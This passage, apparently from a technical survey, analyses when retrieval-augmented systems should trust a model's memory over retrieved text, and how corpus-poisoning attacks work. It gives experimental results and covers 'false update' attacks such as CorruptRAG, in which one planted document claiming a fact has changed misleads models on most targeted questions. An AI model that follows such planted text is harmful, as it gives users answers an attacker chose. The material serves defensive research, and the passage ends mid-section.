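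For a one-year-old model, the formula puts the probability that an answer has changed close to 100% for every RecencyQA class from "an hour" to "a month", so confusing those classes with each other does no harm. Confusing "a year" with "a few years" is harmful, because the probability falls from 63% to 22% if "a few years" means about four. Overall accuracy on the twelve classes is therefore a poor guide to how well a classifier would route questions, and accuracy on the slowest classes would be a better one.

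A rough check against real data comes from Zhang and Choi, who report that 48% of the answers in their test set changed between 2018 and 2021. If all the facts changed at the same rate, the average time between changes would be about 4.6 years. The set contains only questions whose answers depend on time, so the figure does not describe questions in general.

### Where a constant rate is a bad assumption

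Many facts change on a schedule. A person's age changes once a year, so a remembered age is certain to be wrong after a year, whereas the formula gives a 63% chance. The presidency of the United States normally changes hands only on 20 January after an election. If a model's training ended just after an inauguration, the chance that the president has changed within a year is far below the formula's 22%, but if it ended just before a scheduled handover, the chance is close to 100% a month later. For facts like these, a system should look up the date of the next scheduled change.

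Some answers also become more likely to change the longer they have held. If the rate of change is constant, the time since the last change does not matter. Zhang and Choi also ignored this time for simplicity and acknowledged that doing so causes errors. Suppose a post usually lasts four years and its holder had served for three and a half when training ended. A year later, the model's age is one year, well below four, so their comparison would favor the remembered name even though the holder has probably left.

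An answer can also change and then change back. The formula gives the chance of at least one change, which overstates the risk that the old answer is wrong if a former officeholder returns or if the question has only two possible answers, as in BoolQ.

The assumption fails most badly when the rate depends on events. Suppose the lead in the Winter Olympic medal table changes five times during each Games and never between them. That averages one change every 0.8 years, so the formula gives a one-year-old model a 71% chance of being out of date. If no Games have taken place since training, the true chance is zero. If one has, it is close to 100%. A better version replaces a/T with the expected number of changes since training:

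P(stale) = 1 − exp(−∫ r(t) dt),

where r(t) is the rate of change at time t and the integral runs from the end of training to the present. With five expected changes, this gives 99%. To estimate r(t), though, the system has to know what has happened since training, and it can learn that only from retrieved text, which an attacker may have planted.

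## Whether models obey a decision to trust one source

A router can correctly choose the model's memory for a question and still get a wrong answer, because the model may follow retrieved text if it is in the prompt. The model may also ignore the text when the router chooses retrieval. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found both failures.

### How readily models give up their own answers

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, a preprint by one independent researcher, tested five models on 450 questions from PopQA, with 150 from each of three bands of page views. For each question, the researcher picked a wrong answer of the right kind and put it in one confident sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." (The film's director was Gus Trikonis.) The models saw this sentence in four settings:

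- **Sentence alone:** the prompt contained only the sentence and the question.
- **Reminder:** the prompt first reminded the model of its closed-book answer.
- **Earlier turn:** the closed-book answer appeared as the model's own previous message, and the user then announced that a new source disagreed.
- **Instruction:** the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge. This test used only 100 questions.

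The last four columns show how often each model gave the false answer:

| Model | Closed-book accuracy | Sentence alone | Reminder | Earlier turn | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
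| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

With the sentence alone, every model except Llama followed it at least 96% of the time. GPT-5.5 and Claude followed it somewhat less often when their own answers were in the conversation, while Gemini hardly changed. With its own answers present, DeepSeek followed the sentence in 53.4% of responses and gave neither answer in another 25.5%, so it stuck to its remembered answer less often than the 53.4% alone suggests.

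Most of the models were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. In the reminder setting, GPT-5.5 abandoned its closed-book answer 98.2% of the time when it was right and 98.3% when it was wrong. Only Llama showed a clear difference, abandoning 56.6% of right answers and 83.0% of wrong ones. A system that retrieves text for a question the model can already answer therefore can't rely on the model to keep that answer.

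### Telling the model which source to use

The instruction changed the models' behaviour far more than the other settings did. When the prompt told them to use only the document, all five gave the false answer essentially every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge, the three closed models mostly stopped following the sentence, but Llama still followed it about half the time and DeepSeek 71% of the time.

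These percentages seem to leave out responses that gave neither the false answer nor the model's remembered answer. The preprint's breakdown by popularity works out to 5 of the 100 questions for GPT-5.5, 5 for Claude, 6 for Gemini, 41 for Llama and 63 for DeepSeek, all lower than the overall rates. If omitted responses explain the gap, Gemini gave neither answer about half the time and Claude about a third of the time, so models that rejected the text did not always return to their remembered answer.

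Under the routing rule, models would get this instruction only for well-known subjects, where they obeyed it best. On the 33 questions in the most-viewed band, Claude never followed the false sentence, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed it once each, Llama nine times and DeepSeek 13 times. The test was fairly easy, though, because the false answers were picked at random from the right category, and an attacker would choose more believable ones. For example, one false sentence named Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC, as the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

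Plausibility turns out to matter a great deal. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, used passages instead of single sentences. They started from questions for which real sources support different answers, such as whether most people in the Indian village of Kodimunai work in fishing or in fields like medicine and IT. They asked each model about every answer in several wordings, and kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the others. The model then saw one of three passages:

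- a passage that supported its own answer;
- a plausible contradiction, usually the real passage behind the other answer;
- an implausible contradiction, which GPT-4o wrote by editing a real passage.

The prompt required the model to ignore the passage and choose one of four answers based on its own belief. A response counted as correct if it matched the answer the model had accepted earlier, so the scores below measure obedience rather than factual accuracy.

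| Model, told to use memory | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62.6% | 18.4% | 51.4% |
| OLMo2-7B | 55.7% | 11.9% | 31.2% |
| OLMo2-13B | 57.5% | 31.6% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8% | 48.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.7% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.2% | 33.7% | 71.8% |

GPT-5.2 had the largest drop in the table, losing 55.5 points when the passage plausibly contradicted it. Passages that also explained why the other answer was right hurt the open models' performance even more. Given these passages, Qwen2.5-14B stuck to its remembered answer only 4.1% of the time.

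The opposite instruction, to use only the passage, also failed. Under it, Qwen2.5-14B scored 87.4% when the passage agreed with its memory, 70.2% when the passage plausibly contradicted it and 41.6% when the contradiction was implausible. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with agreeing ones. Firmer wording did not solve the problem. With plausible contradictions, Mistral-7B kept to its memory 15.3% of the time under a neutral instruction and 23.1% when told it "MUST strictly and exclusively" use its own knowledge. Across all tasks, the firmest wording lowered OLMo2-7B's average score from 44.5 to 30.8.

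GPT-5.5's 6% and GPT-5.2's failure on two-thirds of plausible contradictions come from different tests as well as different models. Sun, Bai and Dredze used questions on which reputable sources disagree, so a model may have known both answers and held its own only weakly. They also let models choose more than one option, so some failures may be responses that named both answers. That can explain only a little for the open models, whose scores were at most about 6 points higher with partial credit. GPT-5.2 recovered to 71.8% with implausible passages, which suggests that the quality of the text explains much of the difference. An instruction to use memory therefore works worst against plausible text, which is what a careful attacker would write.

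### Whether popularity or change makes a model resist

An instruction to trust one source matters most when a model favours the wrong source by default. Two studies disagree about what determines which source a model favours. Marjanović and colleagues in Augenstein's group used DynamicQA (2024), their dataset of static, changing and disputable facts, to measure how far a contradicting context shifted the meaning of a model's likely answers. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, the shift correlated at −0.27 with how often the fact changes and at only −0.10 with popularity. Models therefore resisted the context most on changing facts.

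The preprint got a different result with its PopQA questions. In the earlier-turn setting, the odds of following the false sentence fell by 31% to 40%, depending on the model, with each 2.7-fold increase in page views. GPT-5.5 followed it 94.6% of the time in the least-viewed band and 71.0% in the most-viewed. (The preprint's discussion gives 94.6% as the rate for well-known facts, which contradicts its results table.) The researcher also counted how often people had edited each subject's Wikidata entry, as a stand-in for how often its facts change. Edit counts did not help predict resistance and had almost no correlation with page views.

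The choice of dataset probably accounts for much of this. PopQA's facts hardly ever change, so a measure of change can't predict much there. Volunteers who edit a film's entry are usually tidying it, and the preprint counted edits to the whole entry rather than to the fact in question. DynamicQA includes facts that have changed over time, such as who is prime minister, and a model may have learned several competing answers to those. The studies also measured different outcomes, with DynamicQA recording shifts in probability and the preprint recording whether the model switched answers.

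Both findings could therefore be right. Popularity could be the deciding factor among stable facts, while change matters more once a set includes changing ones. If so, models lean the way the routing rule requires for famous and obscure subjects, but the wrong way for volatile questions. In the preprint, models always followed the instruction to "use only the document", but they were tested on stable facts, so the result does not show that they would follow a document as readily about a new prime minister. Testing page views and rates of change together on volatile questions would settle more of the dispute.

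Even the effect of popularity depends on the model and the prompt. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Seventeen of the models gave the remembered capital clearly more often for countries whose names are common in ordinary text. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B did not show this effect. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these two models may have seen enough text to learn even rare facts well, or that the study's measure of word frequency may not match the training data. A simpler possible explanation is that there was almost no variation for popularity to explain, because the two models gave the remembered capital only 0.0% and 2.1% of the time with this prompt.

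When the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead of a question, the same two models chose the remembered capital about 95% of the time. Training after the initial phase also had inconsistent effects, lowering the use of memory by 12.7 points on average in Qwen3 and raising it by 20.9 points in one version of Ministral-3. These models received plain text rather than the usual chat format, so the exact figures may differ in chat. But a developer who relies on wording to make a model trust one source would have to retest that wording for every new model.

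### Removing the passages

A surer way to make a model use its memory is to leave the passages out of the prompt, either by skipping the search or by discarding the results and asking the question again. This also removes a distraction that remains when the model is only instructed to use its memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites an experiment in which six models disregarded an answer in their memory in over 60% of cases after receiving a passage, even an irrelevant one.

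Removing retrieved passages can raise or lower accuracy. *TrustMargin* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaMA-3.1-8B with and without 20 retrieved passages on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The scores are F1, which gives partial credit to answers that share words with the correct one. On CWQA, a set of complex web questions, the model scored 43.5 without passages and 38.3 with them. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it scored 31.0 without passages and 34.3 with them. The effect of routing on accuracy therefore depends on how well the router picks which questions to answer without passages.

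### Choosing between two finished answers

The third method has the model answer twice, once with the passages and once without, and then chooses between the answers. Astute RAG and a defence called TrustRAG also weigh the model's internal knowledge against the retrieved text. TrustMargin chooses using the model's own probabilities, without any training or a second model as judge.

Let y_M be the closed-book answer and y_R the answer with passages. For each answer y, the system computes three scores, each an average log-probability per token:

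- Q(y), when the model sees only the question;
- B(y), when it sees both the question and the passages;
- P(y), when it sees only the passages.

The first comparison measures how plausible the retrieved answer is to the model's memory:

M_prior = Q(y_R) − Q(y_M).

The second measures how well each answer fits the question in light of the passages. A passage can make a name likely just by repeating it, so the system subtracts P(y), the score the answer gets without the question:

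M_bind = [B(y_R) − P(y_R)] − [B(y_M) − P(y_M)].

The total is M = M_prior + 0.5 × M_bind. The system uses the retrieved answer if M is above −1.5 and otherwise keeps the closed-book answer. Because the threshold is negative, the system can use the retrieved answer even if that answer is somewhat less likely based on the model's memory.

This example uses two questions with invented scores. For the capital of Australia, the model's answer from memory is Canberra, and a planted page gives Sydney. For the year the station at Dombås opened, its answer from memory is a guess of 1921, and a passage gives 1913.

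| Score | Canberra (memory) | Sydney (retrieved) | 1921 (memory) | 1913 (retrieved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q, question only | −0.1 | −3.0 | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| B, question and passages | −2.5 | −0.1 | −3.0 | −0.1 |
| P, passages only | −3.0 | −1.0 | −3.5 | −2.0 |

For Australia, M_prior is −2.9 and M_bind is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so M is −2.7 and the system keeps Canberra. For Dombås, M_prior is −0.6 and M_bind is 1.9 − 0.5 = 1.4, so M is 0.1 and the system answers 1913. The routing rule would recommend both choices. But the formula has no term for the chance that a fact has changed. If a model's confidence in a former prime minister's name matched its confidence in Canberra, the scores would look like those for Australia, and the system would reject the current name.

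The table gives average F1 over the two datasets. A perfect chooser would always pick the better of the two answers. *Decide Then Retrieve*, the uncertainty-based system described earlier, makes its decision before the model reads anything.

| Model | Closed-book | With passages | *Decide Then Retrieve* | TrustMargin | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 24.8 | 26.2 | 28.4 | 29.0 | 37.3 |
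| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 31.6 | 27.7 | 32.0 | 35.5 | 42.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 37.3 | 36.3 | 37.7 | 42.6 | 50.2 |

With the largest model, TrustMargin gained 5.4 points over the better fixed policy, 41% of what a perfect chooser would have gained. It favoured the retrieved text, choosing the retrieved answer 76% of the time when that was better but keeping the closed-book answer only 60% of the time when that was better. Xu, Liu and colleagues attribute many of the remaining errors to misleading passages that mention names related to the question. When they replaced most of the passages with random ones, the system chose the retrieved answer less often, but random text is a much weaker test than a document written to support a false answer.

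Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, choose by stability instead. Their systems judge whether claims are true. The model judges each claim K times without evidence and K times with it, and each time the system records p, the probability of "true". It then measures how much the K values disagree:

J = H(average of p) − average of H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

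J is zero if every run gives the same probability and grows as the runs disagree. The system keeps the verdict from memory if

J(memory) − J(evidence) ≤ τ,

where τ is between −0.08 and −0.06. Memory therefore wins only if it is steadier than the evidence by at least that margin.

Suppose two runs from memory both give 0.9, while two runs with evidence give 0.9 and 0.3. J(memory) is 0. J(evidence) is H(0.6) minus the average of H(0.9) and H(0.3), or 0.971 − 0.675 = 0.296. The difference is −0.296, so the system keeps the verdict from memory. If a convincing false article instead makes both runs with evidence give 0.1, J(evidence) is 0, the difference is 0, and the system follows the article. J can't be negative, so the system follows the evidence whenever J(evidence) is below 0.06, however sure the model was beforehand. The method can therefore catch misleading evidence only if it makes the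 runs disagree enough.

The results fit this weakness. With five runs of each kind, accuracy across six models was 63% to 69% with correct evidence but only 51% to 59% with incorrect evidence, on claims where guessing would score about 50%. On four of the six models, the method had the highest average of these two accuracies among the ways of choosing that Sun, Shang and colleagues tested.

Using memory alone might sometimes have done better than the stability method. In another part of the study, Qwen3-32B judged 87.7% of claims correctly without evidence, while the stability method averaged 63.0% with the same model, though the two figures may come from different sets of claims. Misleading evidence cut the model's accuracy from 87.7% to 44.7%, even though it had given the same correct verdict in every run without evidence for most of those claims.

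### What each method costs

None of these studies compared all three methods on the same questions, but the evidence favours removing the passages once a router has chosen memory. Only this method guarantees that the model follows the router's decision, and it works with closed models. The drawback is that retrieval can't help when the router chooses wrongly, and any conflict between the passages and the model's memory goes unnoticed.

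An instruction to trust one source adds only a few words to the prompt and keeps the passages available for citation. It may be enough when the model is a strong closed one, the subject is famous and the false text is crude. But its failures against plausible passages make it a poor safeguard where attackers can plant documents. No other technique is clearly better across models. Augenstein's group compared ways of controlling how models use their context, from prompts to changes in the models' internal activity, and found that none was best overall.

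Answering twice is the best choice when the router's decision is uncertain, because it can recover some of the questions on which a fixed policy would fail. TrustMargin needs access to token probabilities, two generated answers, and up to six scores, four of which require processing the passages. The stability method needs ten runs per claim at the setting used for the main results, although three of each kind did nearly as well in tests on Llama3-8B. Neither method enforces the router's choice, since each makes its own decision and can override it. A designer who wants to record conflicts could generate both answers, show the user the one from the router's chosen source, and log any disagreement.

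When the router chooses the retrieved passages over the model's memory, the system can't delete what the model learned in training, as it could remove the passages in the opposite case. It has to rely on instructions or choose between answers, and both methods can fail when the model assigns high confidence to outdated information.

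## How much accuracy the routing rule recovers

Even if a system enforces every routing decision, for example by removing the passages whenever the router sends a question to memory, it gains accuracy only where memory is the better source. The gain depends on how often each source is right for each type of question and on how many questions an attacker has targeted.

### When the context is the better source

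Take any class of questions, such as volatile ones, and define four quantities:

- p is the share that the model answers correctly from memory.
- r is the share that it answers correctly with the context when nobody has planted documents.
- q is the share that it answers correctly with the context when an attacker has planted documents for the question.
- α is the share of questions for which an attacker has done this.

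With the context, the model gets r of the untouched questions right and q of the poisoned ones. The context is therefore the better source when

(1 − α)r + αq > p.

If poisoning lowers accuracy, so that q is below r, the two sources are equally good when the poisoned share is

α* = (r − p) / (r − q).

The context is better below α*, and memory is better above it. If p is higher than r, α* is negative and memory is better even in a clean collection. If p is no higher than q, α* is 100% or more and memory is never better, however many questions the attacker poisons.

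The inequality applies Pham Van and Tran's straight-line formula to each class separately, which is what a routing rule needs.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Let q be 0.20 in every class, and let the other values be:

| Class | Share of questions | p (memory) | r (clean context) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and well known | 60% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Long-tail | 20% | 0.30 | 0.75 |
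| Volatile | 20% | 0.20 | 0.80 |

In a clean collection, always using the context gives 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 82% accuracy. A perfect router, meaning one that classifies every question correctly, uses memory for the first class and the context for the others, which gives 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 85%. This is a lower standard than in the earlier comparisons, where a perfect router always picked a source with the right answer if there was one.

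Now suppose an attacker poisons 10% of all questions, either evenly across the classes or only among the long-tail and volatile ones:

| Collection | Always context | Perfect routing | Gain from routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82% | 85% | 3 points |
| 10% poisoned, spread evenly | 75.8% | 82.7% | 6.9 points |
| 10% poisoned, all long-tail or volatile | 76.25% | 79.25% | 3 points |

Under the even attack, accuracy falls by 2.3 points with routing and by 6.2 points for a system that always uses the context. When the attacker leaves stable questions alone, both systems lose 5.75 points. Routing is still 3 points ahead, but it had that lead before the attack, so it prevented none of the loss.

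The two systems differ only in how they treat stable, well-known questions, so only poisoning in that class can change the gap between them. If α_S is the poisoned share of that class, the gain from routing is

0.6 × [(p − r) + α_S × (r − q)] = 0.6 × (0.05 + 0.65 × α_S).

With α_S at 10% this comes to 6.9 points, and with α_S at zero it comes to 3.

### Why volatile questions get no protection

On volatile questions, the context's accuracy in the example is

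(1 − α) × 0.80 + α × 0.20 = 0.80 − 0.60 × α.

Accuracy from the context falls from 80% with no poisoning to 20% when every question is poisoned, which is the same as memory. The context is therefore at least as good as memory at every poisoning rate, so sending these questions to memory can't reduce the damage. Memory is already wrong four times out of five, and an attack can't make the context much worse than that. If poisoned accuracy were 10%, memory would become better only after the attacker had poisoned 86% of the class. For long-tail questions in the example, that threshold is 82%.

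Equally accurate sources can still differ in how much harm their errors cause. A wrong answer from memory is usually an old fact or a bad guess, whereas one from a poisoned context is the answer the attacker chose. A medical or financial service might reasonably prefer the outdated answer, and the inequality does not account for this.

A system can also decline to answer. Pham Van and Tran's scoring penalises wrong answers but not declining, so under it a system should answer only if its best answer is more likely right than wrong. In the example, the context's accuracy drops below 50% on volatile questions once α exceeds 50%, and on long-tail questions once α exceeds about 45%. Memory's accuracy is below 50% throughout. Beyond those points the system should decline, but it needs a good estimate of α to know when to do so.

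Pham Van and Tran built a system along these lines. The language model first writes down what it knows about the question several times, and a small trained program estimates how reliable each statement is. The system then chooses an answer or declines, using a value the user sets for the share of contexts that are correct. On their GRACE benchmark, it scored 45.3 with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, compared to 29.4 for the best existing method. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 35.0, compared to 27.5. The gains disappeared where the model lacked the relevant knowledge, as it usually does for volatile and long-tail questions.

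### What misrouting costs

The two kinds of routing error have very different costs. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the example system loses on the questions it misroutes:

| Error | Clean collection | 10% poisoned evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Volatile question sent to memory | 60 | 54 |
| Long-tail question sent to memory | 45 | 39.5 |
| Stable, well-known question sent to the context | 5 | 11.5 |

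Suppose the router mistakenly sends the same share m of long-tail and volatile questions to memory. In a clean collection, this lowers overall accuracy by 0.2 × m × (0.45 + 0.60) = 0.21 × m. These errors cancel the router's 3-point gain when m reaches 14%, and beyond that the system would do better without a router. Under the even attack, the break-even share is 37%, because the router's gain is larger and each error lowers accuracy less. Under the attack on long-tail and volatile questions, it is 20%.

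Real routers make errors on this scale. Unified Active Retrieval, the system of four tests described earlier, answered 21.5% of FreshQA's changing questions from memory. In the example, that error rate on volatile questions alone would erase 2.6 of the 3 points. EG-E5's more common error is labelling a stable question volatile, which does less harm than the opposite error in a clean collection. But if the attacker has poisoned that question, the error lowers the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 20%.

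These calculations assume that the router's mistakes are a random sample of the class. Unified Active Retrieval's published results allow a rough check. If the system had picked 21.5% of FreshQA's changing questions at random to answer from memory, it would have scored 59.0%. It actually scored 59.7%, so the assumption works well there. On TriviaQA, where the system answered half of the questions from memory, random choice would have given 65.5%. The system scored 69.0% because its test of whether the model knew the answer picked out questions that the model gets right from memory.

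### Measured accuracy on stable and volatile questions

Pletenev and colleagues measured accuracy by question type for one model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used six older datasets instead of their own EverGreenQA and labelled the questions with EG-E5. The context was always a "gold" passage, known to contain the answer. The table leaves out 2WikiMultiHopQA because EG-E5 labelled only 0.1% of it volatile.

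| Dataset | Volatile share | Stable: memory | Stable: context | Volatile: memory | Volatile: context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 18% | 39.9% | 66.0% | 34.4% | 63.5% |
| TriviaQA | 6% | 66.1% | 74.9% | 58.1% | 68.2% |
| SQuAD | 12% | 17.1% | 62.7% | 16.8% | 59.8% |
| HotpotQA | 10% | 36.7% | 74.6% | 28.2% | 72.7% |
| MuSiQue | 17% | 11.3% | 27.8% | 8.0% | 31.5% |

Memory was somewhat more accurate on stable questions than on volatile ones, as the routing rule assumes. But in every dataset, the context was more accurate than memory even on stable questions. A router that sent all stable questions to memory would have scored about 44% on Natural Questions, compared with 66% for always using the context. On TriviaQA, it would have scored 66% instead of 74%. With a model this small, the rule therefore needs its second condition, that the subject must be well known.

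Pletenev and colleagues write that the model generally benefits more from the context on volatile questions, by up to 30%. That figure is relative; in absolute terms, the context added 1 to 7 percentage points more on volatile questions than on stable ones in four of the datasets, and about 3 points less on SQuAD.

Tests with gold passages overstate how useful the context would be in practice. In tests by Moskvoretskii's group, the same model gained only 5 points on Natural Questions and lost 2.6 on TriviaQA when given passages from a real search. So for fairly well-known trivia, whether r exceeds p depends on how good the retriever is.

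The figures for volatile questions are also hard to interpret, because the outdated answer keys and passages discussed earlier probably flatter the context.

Tests designed around changing information are more informative. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) tests models with questions about documents that exist in successive versions. The model that did best with retrieval scored 25.9% from memory, 58.1% with retrieval and 64.4% when given the relevant document directly. On the two kinds of question that depend most on finding the correct version, no model scored above 12.4% from memory, although all scored at least 49% on multiple-choice questions. The invented value of 0.20 for memory on volatile questions is therefore reasonable, but 0.80 for the context looks optimistic.

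The worked example's value of r for volatile questions may be very optimistic if the collection contains both old and new versions of a fact. *Route to Remember* (2026) tests systems that store facts about a user over many conversations, with later conversations updating some of those facts. Methods that keep the facts as text correctly answered 66% to 69% of questions about stable facts, but only 31% of questions about volatile ones. If r were 0.31 for volatile questions, the context would still be more accurate than memory, by 11 points. Errors on volatile questions would then reduce accuracy much less, and the clean gain would last until the router misrouted 27% of long-tail and volatile questions.

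Results for other kinds of adaptive retrieval show that a gain of a few points can be unstable. In *How You Ask Matters!* (2026), QwQ-32B scored 42.3% on Natural Questions when it always retrieved. It scored 33.1% with a rule based on its token probabilities and 53.5% with one based on the text it generated. Rewording the questions shrank the better rule's lead over always retrieving from 11 points to 3, with large differences between runs. Spelling errors in the questions increased the lead to 25 points. Neither rule uses volatility, and the tests included no planted documents.

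### Accuracy by question type under attack

A search of preprints found no test that routes questions by volatility and measures accuracy on both clean and poisoned collections. The closest is an experiment by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PURPOSE*, which reports clean and poisoned accuracy for different types of question but does no routing. They took 100 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, a set of search-engine queries. They sorted the questions into three types, using a language model and then checking its labels by hand:

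- changing facts;
- fixed facts that new evidence could revise, such as the date of an ancient event;
- facts fixed by definition or scope.

They planted one document per question, using four attacks, and tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Llama-3.3-70B. The table pools the three datasets, weighting each by its number of questions, and includes Astute RAG, which weighs the model's memory against the passages.

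| Type of question | Ordinary RAG, clean | Ordinary RAG, poisoned | Astute RAG, clean | Astute RAG, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing (93 questions) | 79% | 34% | 86% | 72% |
| Fixed but revisable (84) | 74% | 37% | 88% | 75% |
| Fixed (123) | 78% | 36% | 92% | 80% |

The poisoned figures are averages over the four attacks. Wang and colleagues' own attack was more damaging than average, reducing ordinary RAG's accuracy to 17% on changing questions, 29% on revisable ones and 22% on fixed ones. These figures are close to the 20% assumed in the worked example.

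Sending fixed questions to memory would improve accuracy only if the model answered more of them correctly without passages than ordinary RAG does. That means more than 78% in a clean collection, or more than 74% with 10% of questions poisoned. Wang and colleagues don't report closed-book accuracy by question type, so their results can't show whether the models would have done this well.

Astute RAG scored higher than ordinary RAG for every type of question, with and without poisoning, and it does not require knowing whether the answer changes over time. On unpoisoned collections its advantage was 7 to 14 points, well above the 3 points from perfect routing in the invented example. A volatility router would be worth building only if it beat a method like this, not just ordinary RAG.

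Astute RAG's results on changing facts are probably too favourable. The three datasets date from 2016 to 2019, so the models could often have learned the answers marked correct in training. Memory would help much less with real volatile questions, which ask about things that happened after training. On GRACE, where clean contexts always contained the answer, Astute RAG did worse than ordinary methods. It may have done better on these three datasets because a real retriever sometimes misses the answer, and memory can then supply it.

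Some groups are very small; for example, only 18 of the changing questions come from Natural Questions. Wang and colleagues counted a response as correct if it presented both the true and the false answer as plausible. The planted document was among the five retrieved passages for 66% to 100% of questions, depending on the attack and the dataset. Accuracy under attack would have been lower if it had always been retrieved.

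### Which quantities have been measured

Researchers can measure p directly by asking questions without passages, and have done so for obscure subjects and for some changing ones. But each value applies to one model at one time, and on volatile questions it falls as the model ages. Most measurements of r by question type use gold passages or old answer keys, and few use live search with current answers.

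Several studies have measured q, with very different results. On questions that the models could answer from memory, Pham Van and Tran found that accuracy with a wrong context was 8.2% for Qwen and 12.0% for Llama. Wang and colleagues' averages for ordinary RAG are about three times as high, partly because most of the passages in their tests were genuine. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that wrong passages led both GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1 to abandon correct answers, and that LLaMA-3.1 did so more often as the share of wrong passages rose.

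Studies also disagree on whether q differs between stable and volatile questions. Augenstein's group found that false contexts influenced models more on facts that never change, which would make q lower for stable questions. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) suggests the opposite. It had language models grade answers against a reference answer that was sometimes false, and they accepted false references more readily on fast-changing facts than on stable ones. Grading is a different task from answering, so both results may be right. Wang and colleagues found almost no difference between types on average. Using a single value for q in the worked example is therefore defensible, but a large difference in either direction would change how much routing gains under attack.

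The calculation also needs the share of questions in each class. *CRAG* (2024), a benchmark unrelated to the Corrective RAG system, contains 54% static questions, 23% slow-changing ones, 13% fast-changing ones and 10% with answers that change in real time. Its designers chose this mix, so it does not describe what users ask. The differences between its subject areas are more informative. Only 21% of its finance questions are static, compared with 76% of its film questions. If every static question concerned a well-known subject and the other values stayed as in the example, perfect routing would gain 1 point on a clean finance service and almost 4 on a clean film service.

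None of these studies measured α, the share of questions that attackers have poisoned in real use. Researchers choose it in their experiments, and Wang and colleagues set it to 100%. Two related findings are poor substitutes for a measurement. Pham Van and Tran cite a study in which 57% of web queries retrieved paragraphs that contradicted each other, but honest disagreement and old pages also cause contradictions. Augenstein found that retrieved text rarely conflicts with the model's memory in real searches, but this is little evidence about questions on which the model has no firm answer.

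The rule's value as a defence depends largely on α. If attackers poison 1% of questions evenly, perfect routing in the example gains 3.4 points, 0.4 of them from resisting the attack. At 30%, it gains 14.7 points, 11.7 of them from resisting the attack, if the attackers keep poisoning stable questions.

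## Planted documents that claim a fact has changed

The damage from corpus poisoning depends partly on what the planted document claims. Many attacks assert a wrong answer, which the model has to weigh against a competing claim. A *false update* is a planted document that claims the correct answer is out of date and has been replaced. It exploits an intended behavior of RAG, since developers add retrieval largely so that a model will replace old answers with newer ones.

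### Why older evidence stops counting against the document

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and a planted page gives it as Sydney. The model's memory and every genuine page give it as Canberra, which is evidence that the planted page is wrong. Now suppose the page instead claims that the government moved the capital from Canberra to Sydney last month. The model's memory and pages written before then would give Canberra whether or not the move had happened, so they are not evidence against the claim.

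Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let C be the hypothesis that the answer has changed, D the fact that the retriever returned a page announcing the change, and O the older evidence, including the model's memory. If D and O are independent once we know whether the answer has changed, the odds of a change are

P(C | D, O) / P(not C | D, O) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(D | C) / P(D | not C)] × [P(O | C) / P(O | not C)].

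Suppose a planted page claims that Canberra is no longer Australia's capital. Older sources naming Canberra are almost no evidence against this, however many there are, because they would be there whether or not the capital had changed. They would be strong evidence against a page claiming that Sydney has always been the capital, and each additional source would strengthen that evidence. Only genuine pages written after the supposed change count against a false update, so a system needs to know when each page was written.

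A system accepts true updates for the same reasons it accepts false ones, so if it ignored every page announcing a change, it would resist false updates but keep giving outdated answers.

### CorruptRAG: one document per question

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested false updates in an attack called CorruptRAG. The attacker knows the correct answer to each targeted question and plants one document for it, whereas PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack by Zou and colleagues, usually plants five. Without an attack, most of the 50 Natural Questions queries checked had fewer than three passages supporting the correct answer among the top five, so five planted texts would easily outnumber them.

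One version of CorruptRAG uses fixed wording. In the other, a language model rewrites the claim as ordinary prose so that it can also affect related questions. When GPT-4o-mini answered the questions, the two versions succeeded on 92% to 98% of those targeted, depending on the dataset. PoisonedRAG, limited to one text per question, succeeded on 69% to 83%. GPT-4o-mini even accepted updates to facts that can't change, answering that Brazil hosted and won the first World Cup, when Uruguay did both in 1930.

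The researchers then tried to outweigh the planted text with correct information. They generated five passages giving the right answer to each targeted question, added them to the collection, and let the system read ten passages instead of five. The table shows attack success rates, with a range where the two versions of CorruptRAG differed:

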